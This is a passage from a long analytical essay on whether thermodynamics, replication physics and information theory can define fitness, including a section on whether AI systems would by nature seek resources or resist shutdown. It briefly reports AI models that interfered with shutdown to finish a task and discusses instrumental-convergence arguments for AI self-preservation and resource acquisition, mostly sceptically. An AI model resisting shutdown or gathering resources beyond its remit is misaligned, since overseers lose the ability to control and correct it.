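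In the full model, the hot source cools as the engines draw heat from it, which lowers the Carnot limit. An engine with a fixed efficiency stops working once the limit falls to that efficiency. If the limit starts at 0.5, a lone engine of this kind extracts the most work at an efficiency of about 0.29. If two such engines compete, their best responses to each other cycle through efficiencies between 0.15 and 0.18. Engines that keep adjusting their efficiency as the source cools follow the same pattern as those in the table. When two of these adjusting engines compete, the one closer to half the Carnot limit extracts more work. This is Odum's maximum power principle, but it holds only for this kind of engine and contest.

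Cells face a similar trade-off when they make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Babajanyan and colleagues report that respiration yields 18 times as much ATP as fermentation, but that fermentation can be about 100 times faster in muscle. Yeasts and tumour cells often ferment when they compete for sugar, even though this wastes most of the energy. Cells in a healthy body share their supply under central control and mostly respire. The comparison between cells and the model's engines is loose, because cells run on chemical energy at nearly one temperature and the model leaves out what the engines do with their work. Still, even in this simple model no single efficiency is best, because the efficiency that selection favours depends on the resource and the rival.

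### Maximum entropy production

Tyler's universal utility function is entropy production, which writers often confuse with power. *The Entropy of Entropy* points out that Lotka's papers concern energy flow and tend to ignore the formation of entropy. In the heat-engine model, power is highest at an efficiency of 0.3, but entropy production is highest at zero efficiency because it is proportional to (η_C − η)². At zero efficiency the engine does no work, and heat simply leaks from the hot side to the cold, as it would through a metal bar. Zero efficiency still gives the most entropy if we include the entropy produced when the work eventually becomes heat.

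The theorist Rod Swenson stated the strongest version in 1989 as a law of maximum entropy production. According to Swenson, a system with several ways to use up an energy difference will take the path, or combination of paths, that produces entropy fastest within the constraints on it. He presents this as a fourth law of thermodynamics and treats natural selection as a special case. In his account, the organised structures that appear, such as the rolling cells in a heated pan of liquid, are ways of using up the difference faster. A related principle, which many climate scientists have used, predicts only that a system with enough freedom to rearrange itself will settle into the steady state with the highest entropy production.

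The steady-state principle has had some success. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge calculated how much heat the atmosphere would carry from the tropics to the poles if it maximised entropy production. The maximum lies at an intermediate amount of transport, because the transport produces no entropy if no heat moves or if so much moves that the temperature difference disappears. Paltridge's temperatures roughly matched the measured ones, and others have made similar calculations for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan. However, atmospheres don't reproduce, so their behaviour may support a principle about heat flow without being evidence about which lineages succeed.

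Annila and Annila (2009), in *Why Did Life Emerge?*, identify the rate of entropy increase as the fitness criterion and recognise no dividing line between living and non-living matter. In their account, chemical reactions in a primordial pool run in whatever direction reduces energy differences. Any compound that speeds up this process draws more energy and matter into its own production, so faster mechanisms displace slower ones. Their central equation shows that the rate of entropy increase, dS/dt, is never negative, which is the second law of thermodynamics and is compatible with any positive rate. To rank competitors, they must also assume that whatever speeds up dissipation also speeds up its own production.

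Many mechanisms break that link. A forest fire releases in hours the energy that the trees took decades to store, then goes out. A bacterial spore produces almost no entropy, which is why it can survive a long famine that kills its more active relatives. Annila and Annila can reply that spores germinate and help the lineage use more energy over time. But the measure would then be total dissipation over some long period, and to calculate it we would have to know which lineages survive that period.

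In *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, Annila and Baverstock (2026) hold that flows of energy "naturally select" the mechanisms that restore balance soonest. They also call the paths of evolution profoundly unpredictable, because the process changes its own course by using up what drives it. If so, the second law might explain the general direction of evolution without helping to predict what a particular competitor will be like.

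### Two samples of silver

Han and colleagues tried to test Swenson's law in an electrical circuit, where they could measure entropy production precisely and calculate its maximum in advance. They suspended silver flakes in alcohol between two electrodes and applied a voltage. The electric field pulls the flakes into line, and if a complete chain forms, the sample's resistance drops sharply and current flows. A fixed resistor between the power supply and the sample limits the current. The total entropy production is the heat from the whole circuit divided by temperature, and it would be highest if the chain had no resistance.

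They then connected two samples in parallel, so that both always had the same voltage across them. In 14 of 15 runs, only one sample formed a lasting chain. In a typical run at 80 volts, the current through one sample jumped after about 19 seconds, and the current through the other fell almost to zero and stayed there. This happens because a complete chain in one sample lowers the voltage across both, leaving the field in the other too weak to line up its loose flakes. In the remaining run, at 300 volts, both samples formed chains and carried 54 and 44 per cent of the maximum current. In another run, the chain in one sample broke after about two and a half minutes, and the other sample formed one instead.

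The final current averaged 0.976 of the calculated maximum in the paired runs (standard deviation 0.015) and 0.966 in 21 runs with a single sample (standard deviation 0.033). Han and colleagues suggest that competition may make the surviving chain slightly more efficient, though they acknowledge that the difference lies within one standard deviation. The difference is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.008, and over half of it comes from one single-sample run at 45 volts, a lower voltage than any pair received.

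Coming this close to the maximum is less impressive than it looks, because the figure depends on the fixed resistor. By Ohm's law, a chain carries 0.976 of the maximum current if its resistance is about 2.5 per cent of the resistor's. All the paired runs used a 500-kilohm resistor, so any chain of about 12 kilohms would reach that figure, and a piece of copper wire would reach almost exactly 1. With a 12-kilohm resistor, the 12-kilohm chain would reach only half the maximum. In a similar run, with silver nanowires and a 15.9-kilohm resistor, the chain's resistance settled near the resistor's, so the whole circuit stayed at about half its maximum entropy production until the run ended, after some 5,000 seconds.

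Han and colleagues write that the chains show variation, competition, persistence and selection, and that a successful chain gains a kind of physical "fitness". However, the chains leave no copies, so they lack the heredity that Lewontin's conditions require, as the unplugged chess robots do. Someone who defines fitness as persistence, as Bouchard does, could still count the result as fitness. But the two samples were prepared in the same way, and chance differences in the position of the flakes determined which formed a chain first, much as chance determined which twin was killed by lightning.

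The experiment shows how an early lead can exclude a rival by using up a shared resource. It doesn't show that the best producer of entropy wins, because a chain that forms early could presumably keep out one that would have conducted better. A sharper test would pair a sample that forms a poor chain quickly with one that forms a good chain slowly. If the poor chain regularly won, speed of formation would determine the winner, rather than the final rate of entropy production.

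### Which entropy, and within what limits?

The silver chains also illustrate a standing objection to the principle, which is that its supporters disagree about which system's entropy production is maximised. As a chain's resistance falls, the heat it gives off rises until its resistance equals the fixed resistor's, and then falls. At 80 volts with a 500-kilohm resistor, the heat from the chain peaks at 3.2 milliwatts. When the current reaches 97.6% of its maximum, the whole circuit gives off 12.5 milliwatts, but only about 0.3 milliwatts comes from the chain and the rest comes from the resistor. So the chain comes close to maximising the circuit's entropy production while its own falls by about nine-tenths from the peak. Han and colleagues accept this and argue that any such principle must specify whether it covers the structure, its energy supply or both. They compare the shift in heat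 from the chain to the resistor with human history, since power stations and factories now give off far more heat than human bodies do.

An organism's surroundings have no sharp edge, so if we measure fitness by total entropy production, the ranking of variants will depend on where we draw the boundary. For example, a beaver's metabolism produces little entropy compared with the stream it dams, so if we count the stream, the beaver's fitness depends mainly on falling water.

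Another objection is that, whatever rate a system produces entropy at, a defender can describe the constraints so that this rate is the highest possible. The principle would then fit any system, so it would predict nothing. Han and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and they chose an electrical circuit because its maximum rate of entropy production follows from the voltage and the resistor alone. No one can do this calculation for a rainforest or an economy. Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, is sympathetic to the principle but calls it "somewhat ambiguous" and regards its range of application as unsettled.

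There are also counterexamples. The chemist John Ross and his colleagues published objections in 1984 and 2012, and Matteo Polettini criticised another version in 2013. A simple counterexample is a current of 1 ampere dividing between 1-ohm and 3-ohm resistors connected in parallel. Three-quarters of the current flows through the 1-ohm resistor, and the pair gives off 0.75 watts of heat. An equal split would give off 1 watt, and sending all the current through the 3-ohm resistor would give off 3 watts. The actual split produces less entropy than any other.

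Defenders such as Leonid Martyushev and Vladimir Seleznev reply that the published counterexamples fall outside the conditions in which the principle applies. They could say the same of the resistors, which can't rearrange themselves, and add that fixing the current is a different constraint from fixing the voltage. These replies are reasonable for a principle with a limited range, but they are much less help to anyone who wants a measure that works in every environment, because we would first have to find out whether the principle applies in each one.

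Supporters also disagree about the period over which dissipation should be measured. Swenson's law concerns the fastest path at every instant. Segal (2026), in *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life*, argues instead that physics favours the history with the greatest total dissipation, even if the system has to dissipate less for a while to get there. Swenson's version would rank a variant that burns its fuel at once above one that saves some to open up a new source, and Segal's would reverse the order. Han and colleagues apply the principle to whole civilisations and predict that ours, if it survives, will inevitably come to use all the sunlight that reaches the earth. Their evidence is an exponential curve fitted to about two centuries of energy use. They also speculate that very advanced civilisations would compute with almost no waste heat while still producing entropy at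 the maximum rate, so it is unclear what observation would count against the idea.

### The heat released in copying

A more precise link between entropy and fitness would come from the physics of copying. Bacteria divide all the time, but nobody sees two bacteria merge into one and turn the remainder back into food. The laws of motion allow the reverse process and make it almost infinitely improbable. The rarer the reverse is compared with the forward process, the more entropy the forward process must produce on average. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used this relation to derive a minimum for the heat a self-replicator gives off. If it copies itself at rate *g* and decays at rate δ, then for each copy

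heat / kT + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so *kT* is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. Internal entropy is measured in units of *k*. Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour and falls apart once in four years. The ratio of the two times is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If its internal entropy doesn't change, the molecule must release at least 10.5 *kT* of heat per copy. For a molecule that lasted ten times as long, the minimum would be 2.3 *kT* higher. England applied the idea to RNA, to the more durable DNA and to dividing bacteria, and argued from measured data that the minimum is large enough to matter to real organisms.

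England's formula gives the minimum a replicator must dissipate per copy. Some readers have taken this as evidence that selection favours whatever dissipates most, but a minimum doesn't imply that. The minimum doesn't even follow fitness closely. A replicator that makes 2 copies a day and decays at a rate of 1 a day grows at the same net rate as one that makes 1.001 copies a day and decays at a rate of 0.001, yet the minimum is 0.7 *kT* per copy for the short-lived replicator and 6.9 *kT* for the durable one.

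The formula is in dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no universal relation of this kind can exist. The exact reverse of copying requires two copies to meet and one to turn back into raw materials, so its rate depends on how often copies meet, whereas ordinary decay happens to one copy at a time. Kolchinsky concludes that a replicator consistent with thermodynamics cannot both grow and decay back into its raw materials at fixed rates per copy. It may break down into waste instead, but the rate of that separate process puts no limit on the heat copying releases. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) had already objected that death cannot stand in for the reverse of birth, even in a rough lower bound, and that an organism's metabolism gives off heat continuously whether or not it reproduces.

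*Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a different lower bound on dissipation, for replicators in a vessel constantly flushed with fresh fluid. Only types that copy themselves fast enough to replace their losses remain, so types can drive one another out. In England's model, replicators grow without limit in a closed system, where a slow type can keep growing beside a fast one. The newer bound therefore suits Darwinian selection better. Like England's bound, it does not imply that selection maximises dissipation.

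*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) extends England's earlier work beyond replicators. It compares how likely a collection of particles, continually driven by an outside force, is to reach each of two arrangements. The formula for the logarithm of the odds has four terms. An arrangement is more likely if it can occur in more microscopic ways, if lower barriers separate it from the starting point, if the system dissipates more heat on average in reaching it, and if that heat fluctuates less. Greater dissipation therefore favors an arrangement when the other terms are equal, but they can outweigh it. For example, if an arrangement has an advantage of 5 in the heat term and a disadvantage of 8 in the barrier term, the total is −3, and it is only about a twentieth as likely as the other despite dissipating more.

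People often call this tendency dissipative adaptation. Perunov and colleagues offer it as a physical notion of being well adapted that doesn't require deciding where one organism ends and the next begins. They recognize that it differs from biological fitness. They call it meaningless to ask whether blue whales or phytoplankton are fitter, since both flourish in the same ocean and depend on each other.

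Segal turns this conditional tendency into a selection principle. His central assumption is that the odds between two histories depend only on the difference in the total entropy they produce. He compares a molecule that copies itself at a constant rate with one whose copies mutate and improve, so its growth keeps accelerating. The improving molecule eventually dissipates far more, and on this assumption its history becomes overwhelmingly probable. Physics would thus favour the appearance of heredity itself. But the assumption leaves out the number of arrangements and the barriers, which Perunov and colleagues included. The model also assumes unlimited fuel, and Segal notes that the improvement would level off in any real chemistry.

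Effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological growth, has brought the idea into debates about AI. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Objective Functions*, the blogger Waddington (2025), not the biologist of that name, reports that the movement's founders used England's work to present free markets as serving the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Waddington accepts the premise for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion, because a civilisation that slows AI development and survives may eventually use more energy than one that hurries and collapses. The same supposed goal therefore supports either policy, depending on the period over which entropy is added up. Waddington describes the goal as a useful fiction and does not think that the universe, or anything in it, literally pursues it.

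### Selection for function

Wong and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, drop the search for a favoured form of energy and measure how unusual a successful arrangement is. If a fraction *F* of all possible arrangements performs some function at least as well as a given one does, the arrangement's functional information is

I = −log₂ F

If one RNA sequence in a thousand binds a molecule at least moderately well, moderate binding has about 10 bits of functional information. If one in a million binds it strongly, strong binding has about 20 bits. Wong and colleagues propose as a law that a system's functional information will increase if many different arrangements of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend the law to cover minerals, organisms and symbols.

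Their idea of selection is broader than Lewontin's because it does not require copying. They distinguish static persistence, as in a stable crystal, from dynamic persistence, which needs a continuous energy supply, as in a flame or a cell. They also include the generation of novelty, because a system that keeps finding new arrangements can persist when its current energy source fails. Other biologists have taken up the proposal. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* applies it to entities inside the body that need not reproduce, and cautions that the word "function" may mislead, since a tumour can become better at persisting without serving any purpose for the patient.

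The law is hard to dispute, partly because its condition nearly implies its conclusion. If something keeps removing the arrangements that perform a function badly, the ones left will perform it better, and fewer of the possible arrangements will match them. Spencer's phrase had a similar problem. Functional information also can't be calculated until someone specifies the function. A sequence that scores 20 bits for binding one molecule may score almost nothing for cutting another, and the formula doesn't determine which of these functions matters in a given environment.

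Persistence is the obvious function to choose if we want a measure that covers everything. A high score would mean that few possible arrangements last as long in the same surroundings. A granite boulder and an oak might both score highly in one place, but the boulder would score lower in a river that wore it away. The score would measure how rare it is to last that long, but we would still have to study the boulder, the oak and their surroundings to learn why they lasted.

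## What every self-maintaining system needs

Physics might determine what a system must have to last, even if it provides no score for ranking those that last. This claim is more modest than step 1 of the derivation, and more plausible, since nothing that uses energy can run without a supply of it. Some writers think it also explains why very different agents would protect themselves and gather resources, without assuming that the agents reason or have goals.

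### Why a factory needs a digital recipe

According to *Instrumental convergence without agency*, a system that has to outlast its own parts needs a stored recipe that can be copied digitally, a way to take in resources and get rid of waste, and a way to repair or replace whatever does the repairs. The argument for the recipe comes from constructor theory, physicist David Deutsch's proposal to state the laws of physics as claims about which transformations are possible. A constructor is anything that brings about a transformation and can do it again. Catalysts and robots come close, but they make errors and wear out.

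Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, asked how bacteria can reproduce so accurately when the laws of physics contain no design for a bacterium. Her main illustration is a car factory. Nature supplies simple things, such as light, water and small molecules, which on their own perform only simple tasks and never assemble a car. The factory therefore has to divide the job into smaller and smaller jobs, until each is something that happens unaided, such as aluminium oxidising in air. This requires both general-purpose machinery and a program specific to cars that controls what the machinery does and when.

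The program and the machinery both wear out, and something has to replace them in time. The system can rebuild the machinery from simpler materials by following instructions. But if building a new program required instructions for building programs, those instructions would also wear out and need instructions of their own, and so on without end. Marletto concludes that something must copy the program piece by piece, without using any knowledge of what the program is for.

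Copying introduces errors, and a copier can correct them only if each piece has a limited set of permitted values. Suppose each piece stores 0 or 1, and each copy adds a random error of about 0.1. If values in between were allowed, the errors would accumulate, and after 25 copies a piece would typically be off by 0.5, halfway to the wrong value. If the copier rounds to 0 or 1 each time, a piece goes wrong only when a single error exceeds 0.5, which happens about once in 3.5 million copies if the errors follow a bell curve. The program therefore has to be digital, as DNA is with its four bases.

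A bacterium does all of this for itself. Its DNA is a replicator, which carries the recipe, and the rest of the cell is a vehicle, which copies the DNA and follows the recipe to build a new vehicle. The mathematician John von Neumann discovered this logic in the 1940s. A flaw in one vehicle doesn't pass to the next, because the cell builds the next one from the recipe. Marletto calls information that keeps itself in existence in this way "knowledge", whether or not anyone knows it.

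Her argument has limits that matter for other systems. She set out to prove that accurate self-reproduction is possible, not that it will occur. The recipe is necessary only for tasks that are too complicated to happen spontaneously and whose accuracy must be high and improvable. Crystals and short strands of RNA copy themselves crudely without a recipe. She also assumes that the raw materials include no other organisms, which she admits is stricter than real life. Most importantly, only a self-reproducer has to maintain itself, whereas a car factory, for example, can get its new robots from another company.

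Constructor theory is still tentative. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) presents the theory's principles as conjectures and places possible tests of its account of life in the more speculative part of the review. But a sceptic could still accept most of the argument for a recipe. The endless chain of instructions and the need for rounding don't depend on new physics, and von Neumann worked out the logic of replicator and vehicle without constructor theory.

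### Who repairs the repairer?

*Instrumental convergence without agency* credits Marletto with the argument for a recipe. It also uses Deutsch and Marletto's work on information to argue that the recipe's symbols can't be quantum states, since physics forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state. An AI running on quantum hardware would still need ordinary digital records. The essay cites no source for the repairer requirement, which seems to be the essayist's own. The essayist reports having worked out the full mathematics but leaves it out, so readers have no proof to check.

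Suppose a machine depends on a repair robot that can do 1,000 repairs before it breaks down. For the machine to last longer, something has to shield the robot from wear, fix it or replace it. The essayist calls this a closure task. The requirement is nearly true by definition, because 1,000 is the number of repairs the robot can do without help. Two robots that repair each other would meet it, and so would a technician who visits once a year.

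The essayist then matches the three requirements with three familiar instrumental goals: closure with self-preservation, the recipe with goal-content integrity, and the intake with resource acquisition. A bacterium, a self-repairing ecosystem and an advanced AI would all meet these requirements, which is why the essayist calls instrumental convergence a "coarse projection" of a more detailed structure. The requirements also can't rank the systems that meet them. An oak and a staffed data centre both qualify, but we can't infer from that which will last longer. So the argument supports the weak version of the claim about physics, that constraints rule some systems out, but not the strong version.

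The match with goals is the weakest of the three. An accurate copy of a recipe preserves whatever the recipe contains. If developers train a model to accept changes to its goals, any model with exactly the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will accept changes too. An agent with goal-content integrity in Bostrom's sense would resist them.

To separate simple self-repair from motivated repair, the essayist proposes listing the future tests a system could still pass at each point after a disturbance, then counting the different lists. The measure is the smallest count possible for any physical system that meets the same specification. But a combination lock that opens after four correct digits in a row has to distinguish five situations, from no correct digits to all four, while a light switch has to distinguish only two. The lock scores higher but is no more motivated than the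 switch. A high count may show that a system has to keep track of a lot, but that isn't the same as having a motive.

The essayist holds that persistence alone does not lead to strategic resource-seeking or resistance to human control. Yamakawa makes a much stronger claim in *Three-Path Consilience for Dureon*. He calls a mechanism that persists in an environment that disturbs it a "dureon", and gives it five conditions: exchange with its surroundings, adaptation, production of its own parts, a boundary, and continuity over time. He derives the first three from physics, but the last two can't be derived this way because physics doesn't determine what counts as one thing or as the same thing later.

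Yamakawa argues that the pressure towards self-preservation would remain if we removed the goal from Omohundro's argument, since structures that use energy more effectively are more likely to last. But this is an argument from selection, which produces a trend only if there are many structures and some disappear. Hurricanes last longer over warm water, but that doesn't steer a single hurricane back when it moves over cold water and weakens. Yamakawa's argument for self-production in *Three-Path Consilience for Dureon* is also conditional. It holds that a system has to make its own parts because outside supply is unreliable, so it doesn't apply where supply is reliable.

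### Systems that make their own parts

Biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, Greek for self-production, in the 1970s. A cell makes the proteins and membranes it consists of, including the proteins that do the making, and it dies if the process stops. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) treats autopoiesis as the source of all values. A fragile system has to distinguish what helps it from what harms it, and even a cell membrane does this in a simple way by admitting food and keeping out toxins. An outside force drives the flow of energy and matter in a river or a flame. Heylighen argues that evolution has turned that force into an inner drive in organisms, and has also given them inner substitutes for selection that reject dangerous actions before they can kill.

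Heylighen and the essayist agree that a lasting system needs a flow of resources, but they disagree about AI. The essayist counts people as part of the system, so current AI together with its staff, power and hardware already has the structure of a persisting system. Heylighen considers the AI by itself and finds no self-production, because it produces answers for people but doesn't produce its own components. He writes that if the electricity failed, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the power.

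Heylighen concludes that AI systems have no intrinsic motive for self-preservation. He may be right that they lack a motive that comes from self-production, but an agent can have other reasons to stay on. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't build its own parts, and neither do the models that reportedly interfered with shutdown while trying to finish a task. Heylighen also objects to Omohundro's kind of reasoning because no machine could work through the consequences of all its options.

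Self-repair may also be possible without a stored recipe. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a simple model called an autogen, which couples two chemical processes. In one, catalysts help produce each other. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would eventually stop, but the catalysts also produce the container's molecules, so containers tend to form around the catalysts and hold them together. If the container breaks, the catalysts spill out, react again and produce the material for a new one.

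On this account, molecules such as DNA later took over the storage of instructions. The autogen is compatible with Marletto's argument, because she requires a recipe only where accuracy must be high. But if autogens are possible, the essayist goes too far in saying, at one point, that all systems must carry a recipe to survive.

### The free energy principle

Another theory of persistence, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, concerns what lasting systems do rather than what they contain. According to his free energy principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising surprise. Surprise has a technical meaning here:

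surprise = −ln p(o)

where p(o) is the probability of finding that kind of system in sensory state *o*. If 999 in 1,000 readings of human body temperature lie between 36 and 38 degrees, a reading in that range has a surprise of about 0.001 and a reading outside it about 6.9.

An organism can't usually calculate surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a quantity it could calculate instead:

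free energy = surprise + D

Here D measures how far the organism's guess about the causes is from the best guess it could make from the evidence. Since D is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving the guess, which corresponds to perception, or by changing what it senses, for example by moving out of the cold.

Critics object that this redescribes persistence without predicting behaviour. If the probabilities come from the states we usually find a system in, keeping surprise low just means staying in those states. Anything that lasts does that, including a stone that stays at the temperature of the ground. A related objection is that an animal minimising surprise should find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that animals expect to eat and move about, so staying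 in such a room for long would surprise them very much.

The reply rescues the principle, but the prediction now comes from the expectations we attribute to the animal, which we have to study the animal to discover. Biologists likewise had to study honeybees to discover which measure of energy they maximise. Friston has accepted part of the criticism. He compares the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which physicists apply to particular systems rather than test on its own. He distinguishes it from specific models of the brain, which experiments could refute.

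Some of those models have made accurate predictions. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues used one to predict how connections between rat neurons in a dish would change as the neurons learned to separate two mixed signals. The result supports a model of learning in neurons. To predict from the principle that an AI would resist shutdown, we would first have to know that the AI expects to keep running, and the principle doesn't imply that it does.

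### Needing, seeking and wanting

Aristotle used the term "hypothetical necessity" for what something requires to reach a certain end. For example, there must be bricks and beams if there is to be a house. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the idea to AI systems, whose ends come from the people who train and use them. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. Given that purpose, it must be stable and roughly level, even though the wood has no tendency towards being slept on.

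In the same way, Fourie argues, a long task in a place where resources are scarce can make it necessary to acquire more of them, even if no designer asked for that. Shorter planning horizons would weaken this need. A robot with a charged battery needs no more electricity for a ten-minute job, but it does for a month-long one.

What is hypothetically necessary for a system may be supplied by something else. A house needs bricks, but the builder fetches them. Needing a resource is therefore different from having it as a goal. A system needs a resource if it can't last without it, whatever the source. It has the resource as a goal if it chooses its actions by how well they secure it. We can also say that a system seeks a resource if its behaviour changes in ways that tend to secure it, even if we don't know whether it has a goal. The table applies these distinctions to three systems.

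| System | What it needs | Who or what supplies it | What happens when supply falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Wax, oxygen and heat | The candle and the air, with the flame's own heat melting the wax | It shrinks and goes out |
| Swimming bacterium | Food, new cell parts and copies of its DNA | Its surroundings supply food, and the cell does the rest | It changes direction until conditions improve |
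| AI model in a data centre | Electricity, cooling, working chips and stored weights | Power companies, staff and equipment | It stops, unless its task or training leads it to act |

A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax and makes hot gas rise, which draws in fresh air. The flame also persists while the gas in it is constantly replaced. It has no recipe, because burning is simple enough to happen without one. But as Hamidi and Deacon point out, a flame uses up the conditions of its own existence. It needs wax and does nothing to get more when the candle burns low.

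A bacterium does seek food. Heylighen describes how it changes direction whenever it senses less food or more poison, until it is heading the right way. But what it seeks can differ from what it needs. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its behaviour depends on whether a chemical fits its receptors, which in nature is usually a good guide to food.

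Bacteria can also stop seeking things they still need. *Buchnera* has lived inside aphids for more than 150 million years. It needs nutrients as much as its free-living relatives do, but the aphid supplies them, and *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes its relatives use to live on their own, as well as the ability to swim. In return, it makes amino acids that the aphid can't get from plant sap. Depending on aphids is risky because *Buchnera* can't survive without them, but the relationship has lasted far longer than most species do.

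An AI model in a data centre is in a similar position. Its weights are a digital recipe, and technicians replace chips as they fail. The model needs all of this, but the need doesn't affect its behaviour unless something connects the two. A long task might connect them, as in Omohundro's argument. Training might too, although Hamidi and Deacon note that an engineer sets the standard of success for an agent trained by reward, and could reward it for using less power or for shutting down. Competition is another possible connection, and the argument known as substrate-needs convergence relies on it.

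*Instrumental convergence without agency* therefore argues that the important question is when AI systems will take over the repair and supply tasks that people now perform. Taking over these tasks would not by itself give a system a goal of surviving. In 2018 Google reported that it had put an AI system in control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Such a system helps cool the computers there because its operators gave it that job, and it might do the job equally well for computers it never runs on. If people stopped supplying an AI altogether, it would have to secure its own power and repairs or stop running, and physics permits either outcome.

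## What limits on information and computation imply

A system needs energy and repairs to last, but its behaviour also matters. When conditions change, a system whose behaviour fits them will usually outlast one whose behaviour doesn't, so every lasting system might seem to have a use for information. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, by the science journalist Morris (2025), goes further and attributes an "innate proclivity for cognitive enhancement" to cognitive systems of all kinds, from single cells to economies. If that were right, we could predict that any advanced agent would seek knowledge and try to think better. Information theory offers a way to check this, because it links fitness to a quantity that is defined without reference to reproduction.

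### How much a cue can add to growth

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and in general the uncertainty about the environment E is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) × log₂ p(e)

where p(e) is the probability of environment *e*. A cue C, such as early rain, may reduce the uncertainty to H(E|C) on average. The reduction is the mutual information between the cue and the environment:

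I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E|C)

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets at fair odds using tips received over an unreliable line. He showed that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the line transmits information. Populations grow by multiplication, as reinvested winnings do, so the result carries over to biology. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, proved that if all members of a population observe the same cue, it can multiply their long-run growth per generation (the geometric mean) by at most 2 to the power I(E; C), where I(E; C) is the mutual information, in bits, between the environment E and the cue C.

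Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and each plant must develop into a wet type or a dry type before it knows which is coming. A plant that matches the year leaves two offspring, and one that doesn't leaves none. A lineage that produces only wet types dies out in the first dry year. A lineage does best by producing half of each type, but even then it stays the same size, because half its members die every year and the other half double.

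Adding a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the cue carries 0.53 bits. The best response is still a mixture, in which 90 per cent of the plants follow the cue and 10 per cent do the opposite. The size of the lineage is multiplied by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when the cue is right and by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when it is wrong. Over ten generations with nine right cues and one wrong one, the lineage grows by a factor of about 40, which averages about 1.44 per generation, or 2 to the power 0.53. If every plant followed the cue, the lineage would double each generation until the first wrong cue and then die out.

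Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the value of a cue as the largest loss of offspring at which selection would still favour the ability to sense it. Here a plant that can sense the cue must keep at least 1/1.44 of its offspring to do as well as one that can't, so selection favours sensing only if it reduces offspring by less than about 31 per cent.

Bergstrom and Lachmann, in an earlier paper also called *The fitness value of information*, gave a simple argument that a cue with two equally likely values can at most double a lineage's growth factor. Members of lineage A respond to the cue, while members of lineage B can't detect it and choose between A's two responses by tossing a coin. Whatever the cue, about half of B's members happen to do what A's members are doing, so B's growth factor is at least half of A's. The argument works however many offspring each type leaves.

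The limit is this general because it ignores what the cue is about, so it doesn't measure how useful the cue is. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars can contain as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, though few if any species here could use the Martian time.

### The same cue at different prices

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that a cue's value equals its mutual information if individuals have no memory, all perceive the same signal, and survive only if they match the environment. The plants meet all three conditions. The table lists three changes to the example, in which the cue is still right 90 per cent of the time and still carries 0.53 bits.

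| Change to the example | Growth without the cue | Growth with the cue | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.44 | 31% |
| Each plant senses for itself, with independent errors | 1.00 | 1.80 | 44% |
| A plant that doesn't match leaves one offspring | 1.50 | 1.87 | 20% |
| Both types leave two offspring in any year | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

If each plant senses for itself, about 90 per cent match the conditions each year. The errors no longer affect every plant at once, so the lineage grows steadily by a factor of 1.8 without hedging. That gain corresponds to 0.85 bits, although each plant's signal carries only 0.53. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, attribute the extra growth to selection, which favours the individuals that happened to get a better signal. An investor who decides for a whole portfolio can't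 gain this way, because there is only one decision.

The other two changes make the cue less valuable. If mistakes are survivable, avoiding them matters less, and if both types do equally well in every year, the cue is useless. A cue is also useless if it is too weak to change what the organism does.

Random variation can take the place of sensing. The seeds of a desert annual germinate in different years, so a single drought doesn't kill them all. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a few cells switch at random into a slow-growing state in which they can survive antibiotics. A sensor uses resources all the time but helps only when conditions change, so random switching tends to work better when changes are rare.

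*Minimal informational requirements for fitness* (2021) turns the limit around and asks how little information a population needs to reach a given growth rate. The original plants need at least 0.53 bits per generation to grow by a factor of 1.44. This constrains lineages, but plants that leave two offspring in any year can double with no information, so we can't compare lineages' fitness across environments by how many bits they use. Most of this work is also theoretical, though *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests that biologists could measure the fitness value of information in chemostats, vessels where they can control how microbes grow.

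### When ignorance pays

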